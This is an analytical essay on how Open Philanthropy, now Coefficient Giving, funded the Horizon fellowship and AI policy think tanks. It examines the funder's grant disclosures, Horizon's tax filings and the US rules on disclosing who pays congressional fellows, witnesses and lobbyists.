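Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, gave a fuller account to The Chronicle of Philanthropy at the end of November. He traced the idea for the fellowship to his time at CSET, where he had found it risky to hire technical people with no policy experience and had few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate the fellowship because he had never run a nonprofit and had no charity of his own. He called the relationship "really hands-off" and said the plan had always been to create a separate organisation with several donors. Horizon also had a policy of refusing money from anyone who seemed to want specific policy outcomes.

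That policy would exclude a donor who wanted a particular licensing bill passed, but not Open Philanthropy, whose stated purpose was broader. The funder believed that government policy would shape how AI and biotechnology turned out, and it wanted to help people interested in its priority areas gain policy experience. Critics who feared for the congressional agenda were objecting to roughly that purpose. In the replies Politico printed, neither man addressed David Skaggs's point about what the host offices knew about the money.

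Zwetsloot also told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not direct fellows to particular offices. The offices that hosted fellows largely supported his account. Senator Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer.

Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* tested the claim against Horizon's profiles of its fellows. One had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, had studied whether the controls could reduce risks from AI and biotechnology combined. Many effective altruists favour restricting chip exports to China, but so do many national security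 hawks, and anyone who joined either office might well have worked on the subject. The profiles show that some fellows' work suited the movement's aims, but not that Horizon arranged it.

Both Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for congressional fellows. This is a good answer to readers shocked that a charity would pay a Senate aide, but a weaker one to Tim Stretton of POGO, who objected to fellows working on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Scientific associations have policy interests too, such as research budgets, so his standard would also cause trouble for some of the older programmes. But the organisers of the Open Philanthropy fellowship had said in 2021 that they preferred different kinds of candidates from those programmes.

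### Did the programme screen for belief?

Politico had contrasted the denials of screening with the Google document of August 2022, which mentioned candidates who shared the funder's interests. The same document stated that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". Together, the two passages describe a preference for candidates who shared the funder's interests, with some tolerance for dissent.

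Another text from the same month is harder to reconcile with the denial. In its call for the second cohort, Open Philanthropy (2022) wrote that, apart from seniority, it would "largely be looking for" three things, in this order: "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks", aptitude for policy work, and knowledge of technology. Its 2021 call had used nearly the same words but put the first criterion more philosophically, as alignment with the funder's "longtermist interests and priorities".

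Applications for the second cohort closed in September 2022, and placements were due to begin in early or mid-2023. Many of the fellows Politico found in Washington in October 2023 had therefore probably applied under a published criterion of alignment. Horizon had since taken over the programme and may have applied the criterion loosely or dropped it. If so, Zwetsloot would have done better to say that than to issue a flat denial.

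The denial holds if read narrowly. A biologist who worries about pandemics and thinks talk of AI extinction is silly could share the funder's priorities. The 2022 programme page also asked for an interest in, experience with *or* expertise relevant to the long-term effects of technology, so expertise alone might have been enough. The first cohort's application form asked candidates for one policy idea that the government should pursue. The answers let the selectors see what applicants wanted from government, but the question is also an ordinary way to test whether someone can make an argument.

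Zwetsloot's best evidence was the range of work that fellows did. He told the Chronicle that fellows had audited AI tools for equity and studied technology infrastructure in Africa, and that one had helped run the government's free Covid test and mask programme. The Washington Examiner found that some had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and against heavy regulation. Screening strict enough to enforce a belief would have excluded these fellows. The programme most likely favoured people who shared the funder's sense of which problems matter, without requiring them to share its conclusions. The evidence is therefore stronger against the charge of indoctrination than against the charge of a skewed agenda.

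### Motive and position

Levine told Politico that it was "misguided" to think that the funder, its donors or its grantees were motivated by "pecuniary interests". He pointed out that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 paid for safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic although he sat on its board. Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic himself, promised to put any returns back into philanthropy.

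These statements are about motive, and conflict-of-interest rules normally apply to people with good motives too. Stretton complained that the backers stood to gain, whatever they intended. Some of the links were also personal. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Even if Levine's denial was sincere, a Senate office would have good reason to want to know about that marriage.

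### What the think tanks promised

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, cited "strict guidelines" that stop any funder from influencing its analysis, and said the year's grants did not affect its recommendations about AI. Tessa Baker of CSET acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was still the centre's largest donor but claimed the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Alexa Whaley of CNAS said the think tank takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources for purposes that fit its mission.

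Outsiders could check very little of this. Baker came closest to offering evidence when she noted that some CSET researchers focus on AI's real-world harms, but a list of reports that had displeased the funder would have been more persuasive.

The CNAS reply also doesn't address the grant for Paul Scharre's work, which Bordelon had raised. Even if a think tank takes no institutional position, a donor can choose to support an employee who holds a firm one.

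At RAND, Matheny was free to spend the Open Philanthropy grants as he saw fit. This supports Hiday, because a funder that wanted to control the work would be unlikely to give money on those terms. But Matheny was already worried about the same risks as Open Philanthropy, and had recommended licensing both to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, so the funder had little need to give him instructions. Hiday added that Matheny's seat on the trust that helps to govern Anthropic had gone through a conflict-of-interest review, and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". This addresses Matheny's own finances but not the wider complaint.

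### The two unanswered questions

Levine would not give Politico the total spent on fellows since the first grant, saying it depended on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend for another year. That is a reason not to give a final cost, but it doesn't justify withholding the amount already spent, which later extensions couldn't change.

Zwetsloot had not answered Bordelon's question about Open Philanthropy's share of the budget. He told the Chronicle that the funder's launch grants had given Horizon "some runway" and that Horizon now needed a wide range of donors. The Chronicle named two other donors, the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and reported that Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence.

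Later tax filings give a rough figure. Grantable, a website that compiles such filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024.

| Source of the money | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $11.9 million | 40% |
| National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $14.0 million | 46% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | 11% |
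| Six other funders | $0.8 million | 3% |

The founding funder's share was therefore at least 40% of the recorded money. The upper limit is much harder to find, because the charities in the second and third rows pass on money for many donors and the filings do not name the donor behind each grant. Open Philanthropy often made its own grants through the two charities in the second row. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $6.5 million came in 2022, when Horizon was just starting, and may well have been one of the launch grants that Zwetsloot mentioned. Counting it would raise the share to about 61%, and including everything in the second row would raise it to 86%.

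Horizon increasingly emphasises the number of its donors. It told the Washington Examiner in late 2025 that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum, as do our many donors". It does have many donors, and the Lonsdale fund, which appears to belong to the family of the conservative technology investor Joe Lonsdale, supports the claim about ideology. But the six smaller funders in the filings gave 3% between them. The Lonsdale fund is not listed under its own name, perhaps because it too gives through one of the large charities. If so, this arrangement hides both how much Horizon depends on one donor and some of the evidence that it has others.

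### The argument among effective altruists

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how fair the Politico article was. Several thought Bordelon had held the movement's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had asked what the claims of catastrophe were based on and how likely they were, and one commenter replied that effective altruists had written about those questions at enormous length. Another complained that the article rejected Levine's argument about licensing without giving reasons. That complaint is only partly right, because Deborah Raji had given a reason earlier in the article.

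Others accepted part of the criticism. One commenter believed that Open Philanthropy had tried not to use the fellows for its own staff's benefit, but thought it entirely reasonable to raise the investments, the board seat and the marriage, and said that people who trusted the funder less were not necessarily arguing in bad faith. The commenter also guessed, with about 70% confidence, that Horizon would look no riskier when compared with the usual ways companies and foundations court Congress, and invited correction. That comparison would be more useful than most of what either side has said about Horizon, but doing it properly would take months.

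A further commenter told fellow members to stop blaming lazy journalists, saying that most of the movement's writing on AI assumed readers who already accepted the premises and that the funder's influence in Congress was a fact. The commenter also asked why a movement that measures the results of health charities so carefully had spent so much on AI safety with so little measurement. Another worried that funders' wish to keep their influence inside AI companies made them reluctant to pay for public campaigns to pause AI development, and that the companies would face too little pressure as a result. Politico's critics feared instead that ties to the companies would produce too much talk of catastrophe.

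### Muehlhauser's explanation in 2024

The funder gave its fullest account of its AI policy work in November 2024, when Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2024), posted a list of clarifications on the same forum in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He addressed it mainly to effective altruists but also answered outside critics in several points.

Levine wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies. They funded many people and organisations to develop and debate ideas, and these grantees often disagreed and sometimes supported opposite policies. He said the funder had supported hundreds of people who rejected some basic premise of its work on catastrophic risk, including the premise that AI poses such a risk at all. He added that grantees regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose. This is a better reply to Stretton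 than Levine's denial of a financial motive, because anyone can compare a grantee's proposals with a company's lobbying.

Muehlhauser also wrote that most of the money in this area had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge, not to advocating specific measures. He meant this to be reassuring, but the critics in Politico's coverage might take it as confirming their concern, since their original objection was to a network of people.

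Muehlhauser's remarks on party politics caused the most trouble. Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He wrote that almost all the US work the funder supported was nonpartisan or bipartisan, but that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre. He therefore considered work that engaged conservatives urgent, and said his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects "to several funders".

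A reader asked whether to infer anything from this sentence's omission of Good Ventures, by far the largest of those funders. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said some time earlier that it did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and fell far short of a refusal to fund anything even slightly right of centre. He thought good projects were scarcer than money, and said other donors had millions of dollars available for them, perhaps tens of millions. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant, but he did not answer in his later replies.

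The first reader thought a donor was entitled to decline causes that conflict with its values, but objected to the vagueness, because people choosing a career or planning a new organisation need to know what such a dominant funder will not support. The head of an organisation that had lost some of its Open Philanthropy funding went further, arguing that most readers of the original note would have concluded that Good Ventures had no such reluctance. This critic also estimated that Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser rejected the figure, particularly for his own team, but did not supply another. The critic had a grievance, but the complaint about the wording was sound, as the qualification came out only because someone asked.

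Muehlhauser cited Horizon's fellows as an example of work that Good Ventures did fund and that regularly engaged Republicans. The Washington Examiner's later count supports this, with nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as placements at the conservative Heritage Foundation. In 2026 Horizon ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. According to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), many past participants have gone on to that fellowship or to Horizon's.

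The limits loosened on 1 October 2025, when Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. It hoped to give clearer parameters later. Applicants had never known exactly what the earlier limits were.

### A new name and later answers

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It said it changed its name mainly because it now worked with many donors, while outsiders still saw it as synonymous with Good Ventures. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director added that people confused it with better-known organisations and that "Open" no longer fitted well. In 2014 the word had referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency. At the time, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote openly about the possible downsides of new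 hires. As the organisation grew, "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well", and openness became one value among several.

Eight days before the name change, Fortune reported an attack on the funder by David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. The leadership had debated a change in February and staff had seen the result in October, so the new name was not a response to that attack. The essay does not mention the critical coverage since 2023, so it is unclear whether that coverage influenced the change. The funder dropped "Open" from its name while its defenders were still citing its openness. It did add one form of disclosure. Each of its programmes became a fund that outside donors can join, with a page that lists the contributors who agree to be named.

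Coefficient has since defended the work more confidently but has given no more detail about the money. Shortly before the renaming, a spokesperson told Roytburg (2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*) that the funder supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised. Sacks had alleged that its money bought propaganda and turned Americans against AI, and this general statement of purpose does not address that allegation.

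The chief executive, Alexander Berger, was more forthcoming in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Berger said that the effective altruist label had "a lot of baggage" and that many staff came from outside the movement, but acknowledged that Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. Asked whether Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", as some perceived it, Berger said "definitely not". Berger added that it did not have the same "personal stakes" as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, despite the family tie that Politico had reported.

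Coefficient has also taken a more visible part in policy. In July 2026 it hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of a think tank that it had supported early on, to oversee US AI policy and government relations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). The hire makes it harder for Coefficient to rely on Muehlhauser's point that its AI teams leave advocacy to others. Berger seemed comfortable with the more visible role. He told Smith that philanthropy could build up expertise in AI safety before governments were ready to regulate, and that the experts it supported were "the kinds of people who could then get hired by the regulators". In 2023, by contrast, Levine had answered questions about government staff by stressing that his organisation had little to do with placing them.

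## What does the public grants database show, and what does it leave out?

Open Philanthropy set out to explain nearly every grant it made, while Coefficient Giving now publishes little more than the basic facts about new ones. The database is still a good guide to which organisations receive money, but it shows little about how much any of them depends on that money, because several legal entities pay the grants and two of them file tax returns that don't name the donor behind each gift. The entry for the first fellowship, for example, doesn't show how much of Horizon's later income came from the funder.

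### From full write-ups to database entries

In its early years, Open Philanthropy wrote in depth about most grants, including its reservations about them. The 2019 page on CSET, which describes a worry about drawing regulators to AI too early, is a late example. Staff skipped some write-ups to save time and others because the recipient disliked what staff wanted to publish. Open Philanthropy thought it helpful that a short page resulting from a recipient's objections would not stand out as extremely unusual. Readers therefore can't infer much from a short page.

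In a 2014 post, Open Philanthropy said it discussed drafts of its write-ups with recipients for weeks or even months, and was generally hesitant to publish anything that made a recipient very uncomfortable. Organisations could withdraw private information, including the fact that the funder had considered them. Open Philanthropy explained that a funder can rarely describe its own mistakes without describing a recipient's failures, and that good organisations might avoid a funder that embarrassed them. But it also said that writing for the public improved its staff's thinking, and that readers could check any claim that looked doubtful. It therefore still considered transparency "a costly but essential goal", though it would reconsider if it found it could do more good without emphasising it.

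Within two years, Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant, as Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the case for working on AI risk, and they still gave only an outline of it. Comments from the general public had seldom helped, and most of the useful criticism came from specialists. Programme officers had also stopped writing a single document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it publicly. Other staff now wrote the public version, which saved the officers time but made each page extra work with no internal use.

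Karnofsky also said that the organisation was using the word "transparency" less, because it suggested completeness, and preferred "openness" and "information sharing". Most grants without a write-up would still get a database entry with the date, amount, recipient and focus area. But he allowed staff to withhold an entry if it might reveal tactics on a contested issue, be seriously misread or expose the funder to harassment. They would wait "until and unless" they found a good way to discuss the grant, so some entries might never appear. He expected such cases to be rare.

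AI policy grants fit these exceptions unusually well. Karnofsky gave AI as an example of an area where the funder could look alarmist to some people and overconfident about technology to others. He also thought that publishing too much about recipients' plans was especially risky in policy work, because it helps opponents prepare. That is a fair reason for discretion, and a group campaigning for a bill would probably give the same reason whoever funded it. But the exceptions are therefore widest for grants meant to influence contested legislation, which critics most want to see. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy used the exceptions often for AI, and its large grants to RAND, CSET and the Center for AI Safety all appeared in the database, but outsiders cannot count the grants that were left out.

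By 2025, Open Philanthropy's communications team usually drafted a grant's page, the staff member who had investigated the grant approved it, and the recipient sometimes saw it too. Open Philanthropy said it published "almost all" grants. It made exceptions for recipients in countries whose governments persecute people who run charitable projects, recipients whose political opponents might benefit from the information, and some who asked for privacy.

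In the middle of that year the funder stopped producing the summary pages, though the old ones remain online. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes the present system, in which each fund has its own database with "the vast majority" of its grants, usually added within a few months. This does not quite match what Coefficient Giving still tells recipients, which is that by default it publishes basic information about all grants and outlines why it made them. It also tells them that it does not typically show them the text before publication, whereas the process described in 2014 involved months of negotiation.

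### What an entry contains

Until 2025, Open Philanthropy ran a single database with columns for each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. A typical AI row recorded $1,610,178 to SeedAI for general support. Anyone can use such rows to add up what a recipient has received and see which programme chose it. The columns weren't always filled in, since a row for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin had no amount. Readers also can't learn much from the title of a general support grant, because the recipient decides how to spend the money.

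The database's grant pages varied greatly in detail. Georgetown University received both the CSET grant, which Open Philanthropy explained at length, and a much smaller one in December 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)* describes the smaller grant in one sentence, as $246,564 for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy. It does not identify the fellow or where the fellow worked. Explaining the larger grant more fully is sensible if the pages are meant to teach other philanthropists, but the smaller one may be more interesting to someone concerned about who is advising the government.

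The Open Philanthropy entry for the 2022 fellowship was much better in this respect because it named all 15 fellows and their hosts. In 2023, presumably for privacy, the funder stopped naming most people on pages about grants to individuals. It also removed names from some old pages, but left the fellows' names in place. A student on a scholarship has a good claim to privacy, stronger than that of an adviser in a Senate office. The policy change makes little difference to the current fellows, because Horizon now pays them and publishes their biographies.

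### Where the money drops out of view

Some entries combine several payments. The entry for the 2022 fellowship does not divide its $2,869,940 between fellows, hosts and running costs, so it doesn't show how much the placement in Senator Heinrich's office cost, or which think tanks received money as well as a free researcher.

AI policy money also comes from more than one fund. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund that has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. The fund supports career changes, research fellowships and the effective altruism movement. Someone who searched only the AI fund's database would miss part of the "talent pipeline" that Tuna described.

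An entry normally names only the first recipient, even when that recipient exists partly to pass money on. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* reproduces an entry for $7,783,000 over two years, which two grantmaking funds in the movement would distribute. The entry doesn't name the people and projects that received the money.

Horizon also makes grants. In 2023 it gave $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, among others, according to Cause IQ, a website that compiles nonprofits' tax data. Nearly all the money Horizon held at the start of that year had come from Good Ventures. That October, Levine and Zwetsloot both cited TechCongress and the Association to Politico as evidence that privately paid fellows were normal. Both programmes are older than Horizon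 and have other backers, so the comparison still holds, but Horizon helped to fund both organisations that year.

Open Philanthropy also publishes only some of its contracts. It published one worth about $22,400 with Big Picture, a Japanese government affairs consultancy, but noted on that page that it typically does not publish contractor agreements. This leaves a gap in the fellowship's early history, because the people who later founded Horizon first ran the programme as consultants to the funder. Their fees may be among the "other costs" in the 2022 entry, but the entry does not list them separately.

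The database also doesn't make clear which entity paid for a grant. Coefficient has an affiliated advocacy organisation, the Action Fund, which can support lobbying more freely than a foundation can. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile by a fundraising data company, lists housing campaigns in three states among the fund's recipients, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group. The funder's database includes a $3 million grant to that group, so it doesn't leave out all work of this kind. But Open Philanthropy said it had "recommended" a grant whichever entity would pay, so a reader who wants to check an entry against a tax return has to guess which entity's return to look at.

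Donor-advised funds make this check much harder. The charity that holds the account legally owns the money and reports the grant as its own, so Coefficient's grants through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust are mixed in with those of many other donors.

Tax rules, rather than secrecy, may explain the use of these accounts. A US charity normally has to show broad public support, or the tax authorities may treat it as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. Coefficient Giving tells recipients that grants from its accounts at the two charities count as public support, while those from Good Ventures or the Action Fund do not. A young organisation with one very large donor would therefore have good reason to prefer the donor-advised route, though its tax record would then make its support look broader than it is.

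The last gap is that recipients' own work may not mention the funding. Coefficient Giving tells researchers who ask whether to acknowledge it in a paper that they may follow the norms of their field, and that "if you would rather leave it out, that's fine too". In separate guidance, it says that those who do announce a grant should describe it as "support" or "funding" and not as an endorsement. None of this forbids disclosure, and Coefficient seems to want to avoid demanding credit. But a congressional aide is much more likely to read a think tank's report than a funder's database, and Coefficient could easily make acknowledgement a condition of its grants.

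### Following the money to Horizon

The funders' filings on Grantable show about $30.1 million to Horizon from 11 funders, but they only narrow the founding funder's share of Horizon's money to between 40% and 86%. Horizon's own tax returns provide a check on that range, and they change several parts of this account.

Horizon reported contributions of $11,937,990 for 2022, which equals the Good Ventures grant of $11,837,990 plus the Action Fund's $100,000. Grantable lists the Good Ventures grant under 2023, but Horizon already had $11.8 million in cash at the end of 2022. It therefore appears to have had no other donors in its first year.

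The public version of the return omits donors' names, but the main donor's contribution can be calculated from its figures, which Civic Intelligence, another tax data website, reproduces. To measure public support, the tax form counts gifts from any one private donor only up to 2% of the charity's total support, a limit of $238,760 for Horizon. Horizon reported that gifts exceeded this limit by $11,599,230. Only one donor can have exceeded it, because two would have given more than Horizon received in total. Adding the limit back shows that one source gave $11,837,990, or 99% of the year's contributions.

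Horizon signed this return on 12 September 2023, a month before Politico's article. So the funder had already made a grant of a fixed and known size when Levine told Politico that spending on Horizon's fellows was "in flux". Cause IQ added the Good Ventures gift to its records in August 2024, ten months after the article.

The later years are less clear. The table below compares the gifts in funders' filings with the contributions Horizon reported. The 2024 figure is an upper limit, calculated by subtracting the investment income listed in Grantable's financial profile of Horizon from Horizon's total revenue.

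| Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and the Action Fund | $11.94 million | – | – |
| National Philanthropic Trust | – | – | $7.53 million |
| Vanguard Charitable | – | – | $3.40 million |
| Other named funders | – | $0.14 million | $0.62 million |
| Untraced | – | $3.79 million | up to $1.01 million |
| **Total contributions** | **$11.94 million** | **$3.93 million** | **up to $12.56 million** |

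The table omits the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $6,451,344 grant because it is inconsistent with Horizon's income. Grantable dates the grant to 2022, but Horizon's income that year could not have included that much. The grant is also larger than all of Horizon's contributions in 2023, and larger than the untraced money from 2023 and 2024 combined, about $4.8 million. The foundation may have recorded the full amount of a multi-year grant when it approved it, with some payments due after 2024. One of the filings or compilations could also contain a mistake. Either way, the grant probably wasn't part of Horizon's initial funding.

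By its own account, Horizon received at most $28.4 million in contributions over the three years, about $1.6 million less than the total in funders' filings. Good Ventures and the Action Fund gave at least 42% of that. If the funder also recommended the National Philanthropic Trust's grant and supplied all the untraced money, its share was 85%. This range is almost the same as the earlier one.

The true figure is probably in the upper part of the range, because the funder has accounts at both charities and tells recipients that the Silicon Valley foundation "only makes grants in this area at our recommendation". But "this area" is vague, and the National Philanthropic Trust serves too many donors for its name alone to prove that the funder was involved. The purposes the charities reported don't show this either. The Trust's $7.5 million is listed under "HEALTH" and the Silicon Valley grant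 under "Education", while a gift of only $104,741 from Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income, has a full description of Horizon's work on AI and biotechnology. Even a recommendation from Coefficient would not prove that Moskovitz and Tuna supplied the money, because Coefficient now advises other donors too.

A search on Granted AI gives a very different result because it covers only the returns of private foundations, which exclude the large charities with donor-advised funds. It finds $12 million for Horizon from four funders, 98% of it from Good Ventures. Someone who used the longer list without checking what the charities were could overcount by treating its 11 names as separate donors. Good Ventures and the Action Fund share a funder, and five of the other names are charities that hold donor-advised accounts. The three other foundations listed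 under their own names gave a combined $350,000, about 1% of the longer list's total.

A share of income also understates how much the first grant mattered. Horizon spent $9.7 million from its founding to the end of 2024, less than the $11.9 million it received in 2022, so the launch money alone could have covered its first three years. At the end of 2024 it had nearly $20 million in net assets, almost four years' spending at that year's rate. It may now be able to survive the loss of any single donor, a kind of independence that its founding donor largely paid for.

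The fellowship's database entry can't resolve any of this. Horizon's 2022 income is accounted for without the $2,869,940. The entry does not name Horizon, and the recipient field is blank in the copy on Good Ventures' site. Levine's reluctance to give Politico a figure also suggests that the database had no public entry for the $11.8 million in October 2023. Either Horizon or Coefficient could settle the question by providing a complete list of grants that names the entity that paid each one.

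Horizon's 2022 return also includes information that grants databases normally leave out. Horizon reported screening fellowship applications that year, so its own people presumably handled the round in which Open Philanthropy advertised for "sufficient alignment" with its priorities. The return also lists Horizon's three board members. Two were its founders, and the third was Helen Toner of CSET, who was also on OpenAI's board at the time.

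### How other large foundations compare

Large American foundations typically publish most of the basic facts in the database. The Rockefeller Foundation gives each grant's date, recipient and amount, with a sentence on its purpose. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Horizons Project to build bridges*, about a group unrelated to the Horizon Institute, gives the amount, approval month, start and end dates, grant type and the countries meant to benefit. Neither format has a place for the funder's doubts. Open Philanthropy's best pages therefore went well beyond normal practice, and the loss of the summaries in 2025 brought it closer to what other foundations publish.

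Some foundations publish information that Coefficient usually doesn't. The Heising-Simons Foundation lists a $15,000 payment to a consulting firm for work on a philanthropic AI initiative, a type of small contract that probably wouldn't appear in Coefficient's databases. The MacArthur Foundation publishes a searchable database, evaluations of its programmes, audited accounts, its tax return and a description of how it invests its money, but it too keeps some planning and deliberation confidential.

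The bigger difference is that outsiders can check MacArthur's list more easily. MacArthur is a single foundation that files a public return listing its grants, so a sceptic can compare the return with the database and look for omissions. Coefficient's grants are spread across the returns of Good Ventures, the Action Fund and two charities that mix them with other people's giving. For a grant from a donor-advised fund, the only public evidence of who recommended it may be what Coefficient or the recipient chooses to publish. Many donors with such accounts publish nothing, so Coefficient's databases add to the public record. But readers have to trust Coefficient's claim that they contain "the vast majority" of the grants.

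## What must AI policy groups disclose by law, and how do rival funders compare?

Coefficient Giving publishes its grants databases by choice. Federal law requires far less, and the requirements depend on where the paid person works and what kind of organisation handles the money. A citizen could look in these places to find out who was paying for a fellow, a witness or an advertisement.

| Whose backers? | Public record | What it reveals |
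|---|---|---|
| A fellow in a Senate office | Supervisor's report, on paper | The immediate payer and the amount |
| A fellow in a House office | None | Nothing |
| A think tank whose expert testifies to a House committee | Witness disclosure form | Related federal grants and foreign government money |
| A group that lobbies Congress | Quarterly lobbying report | Issues and bills, but no general list of donors |
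| A charity such as Horizon | Form 990 | Total gifts, but not who gave them |
| A private foundation such as Good Ventures | Form 990-PF | Its donors and its grants |
| A super PAC | Reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Its donors, some of which may be nonprofits with unnamed donors |
| A 501(c)(4) that runs election ads | Reports to the FEC | Only donors who gave to influence elections |

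### What Congress records about fellows

The House's exception for privately paid fellows involves very little paperwork. The Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023), last updated in June 2026, strongly encourages offices to sign a written agreement with each fellow but mentions no public filing.

House committees have to disclose more about staff on loan from government agencies than about fellows. Under the Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023), each committee files a public monthly report that lists its employees and their pay, along with any agency staff on loan and the dates of each loan. The report doesn't have to list fellows, so the public can't rely on it to find out whether a foundation is paying someone who works for the committee.

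House fellows may not use business cards that suggest the House employs them, which gives a lobbyist who meets one a small clue that the fellow is not a House employee. The House Ethics Committee concedes that the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ, so it is up to the member to keep a fellow away from work that benefits the sponsor.

The Senate's reporting requirement is much stronger. Rule 41, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, covers anyone who works for a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay, unless they normally work there less than eight hours a week. The public can read the reports only by visiting the Senate Office of Public Records, as Stretton explained in his testimony to a House committee during the pandemic, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*.

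Many offices don't comply. POGO read 2,014 forms filed between 1988 and 2016 and found that about 16% omitted the payer and 17% the amount. Among 442 forms from the following two years, about 14% omitted the payer and about 14% the amount. Missing forms are probably a bigger problem than incomplete ones. When POGO checked the alumni list of one fellowship, it found no paperwork for 76% of the fellows who had worked in Senate offices. One senator's office filed 82 forms from 1997 to 2000 and none from 2001 to 2011, although it had fellows in 2009.

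These figures cover many programmes and predate Horizon, so they don't show whether Horizon's hosts file their reports. Someone could find out by asking the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal for the forms. A correct form would name Horizon and state the fellow's pay. It probably wouldn't mention Good Ventures, which supported Horizon as an organisation and did not pay the fellow directly.

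Pay also determines whether fellows must report their own finances to the Senate, which could matter if a fellow had come from an AI company and still owned shares in it. In 2021 fellows had to file a financial disclosure report if they earned at least $132,552, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics, and the threshold is presumably higher now. Horizon's standard base salary of $130,000 is below even the 2021 threshold, but its senior fellows, who earn at least $190,000, would probably have to file.

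### Witnesses and lobbyists

Private witnesses before House committees must submit a disclosure with their written testimony. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), they must list any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments related to the hearing that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also declare whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee publishes the disclosure no later than a day after the witness appears.

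Witnesses do not have to declare funding from private philanthropy. A CSET researcher testifying about AI in 2023 could have declared a small federal grant and left out Open Philanthropy, the centre's largest donor. The current rule does, however, appear to cover positions like Jason Matheny's seat on the trust that helps to govern Anthropic.

Witnesses also have to judge for themselves which funding is relevant to a hearing. Experts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a large think tank with foreign government donors, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee 21 times from 2016 to 2018. They reported no foreign government funding related to the hearing 14 times, according to POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table*. If Congress added foundations to the form, a think tank with general support from Good Ventures could likewise judge that money unrelated to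 the hearing and not report it.

Lobbying law applies to people who contact officials on an organisation's behalf. According to Alliance for Justice's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Act Registration Threshold Increased*, an organisation must register only if an employee makes more than one lobbying contact and spends over 20% of their time on lobbying in a three-month period, and its lobbying costs exceed a threshold. That threshold has been $16,000 a quarter since January 2025, according to guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House.

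The 20% test leaves out a lot of policy advice. Jeff Alstott of RAND shared his plan for licensing AI with about 40 congressional staff, but a scientist with other duties could do that without spending 20% of their working time in a quarter on lobbying. Even a registered organisation doesn't have to report issues that only its unregistered employees work on, as the Public Affairs Council (2024), an association for people who manage lobbying, tells its members. A fellow who advises a senator presumably isn't lobbying, because the fellow works for the senator.

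### What tax returns reveal

Charities such as Horizon must name their large donors to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), although their public returns omit the names. 501(c)(4) groups have not had to give the IRS donors' names since 2020, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024). They must keep a record of the names and produce it if the IRS asks.

Donors' names become public if they appear in a group's application for tax exemption, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Anyone could ask for Horizon's application, though it might not name a donor.

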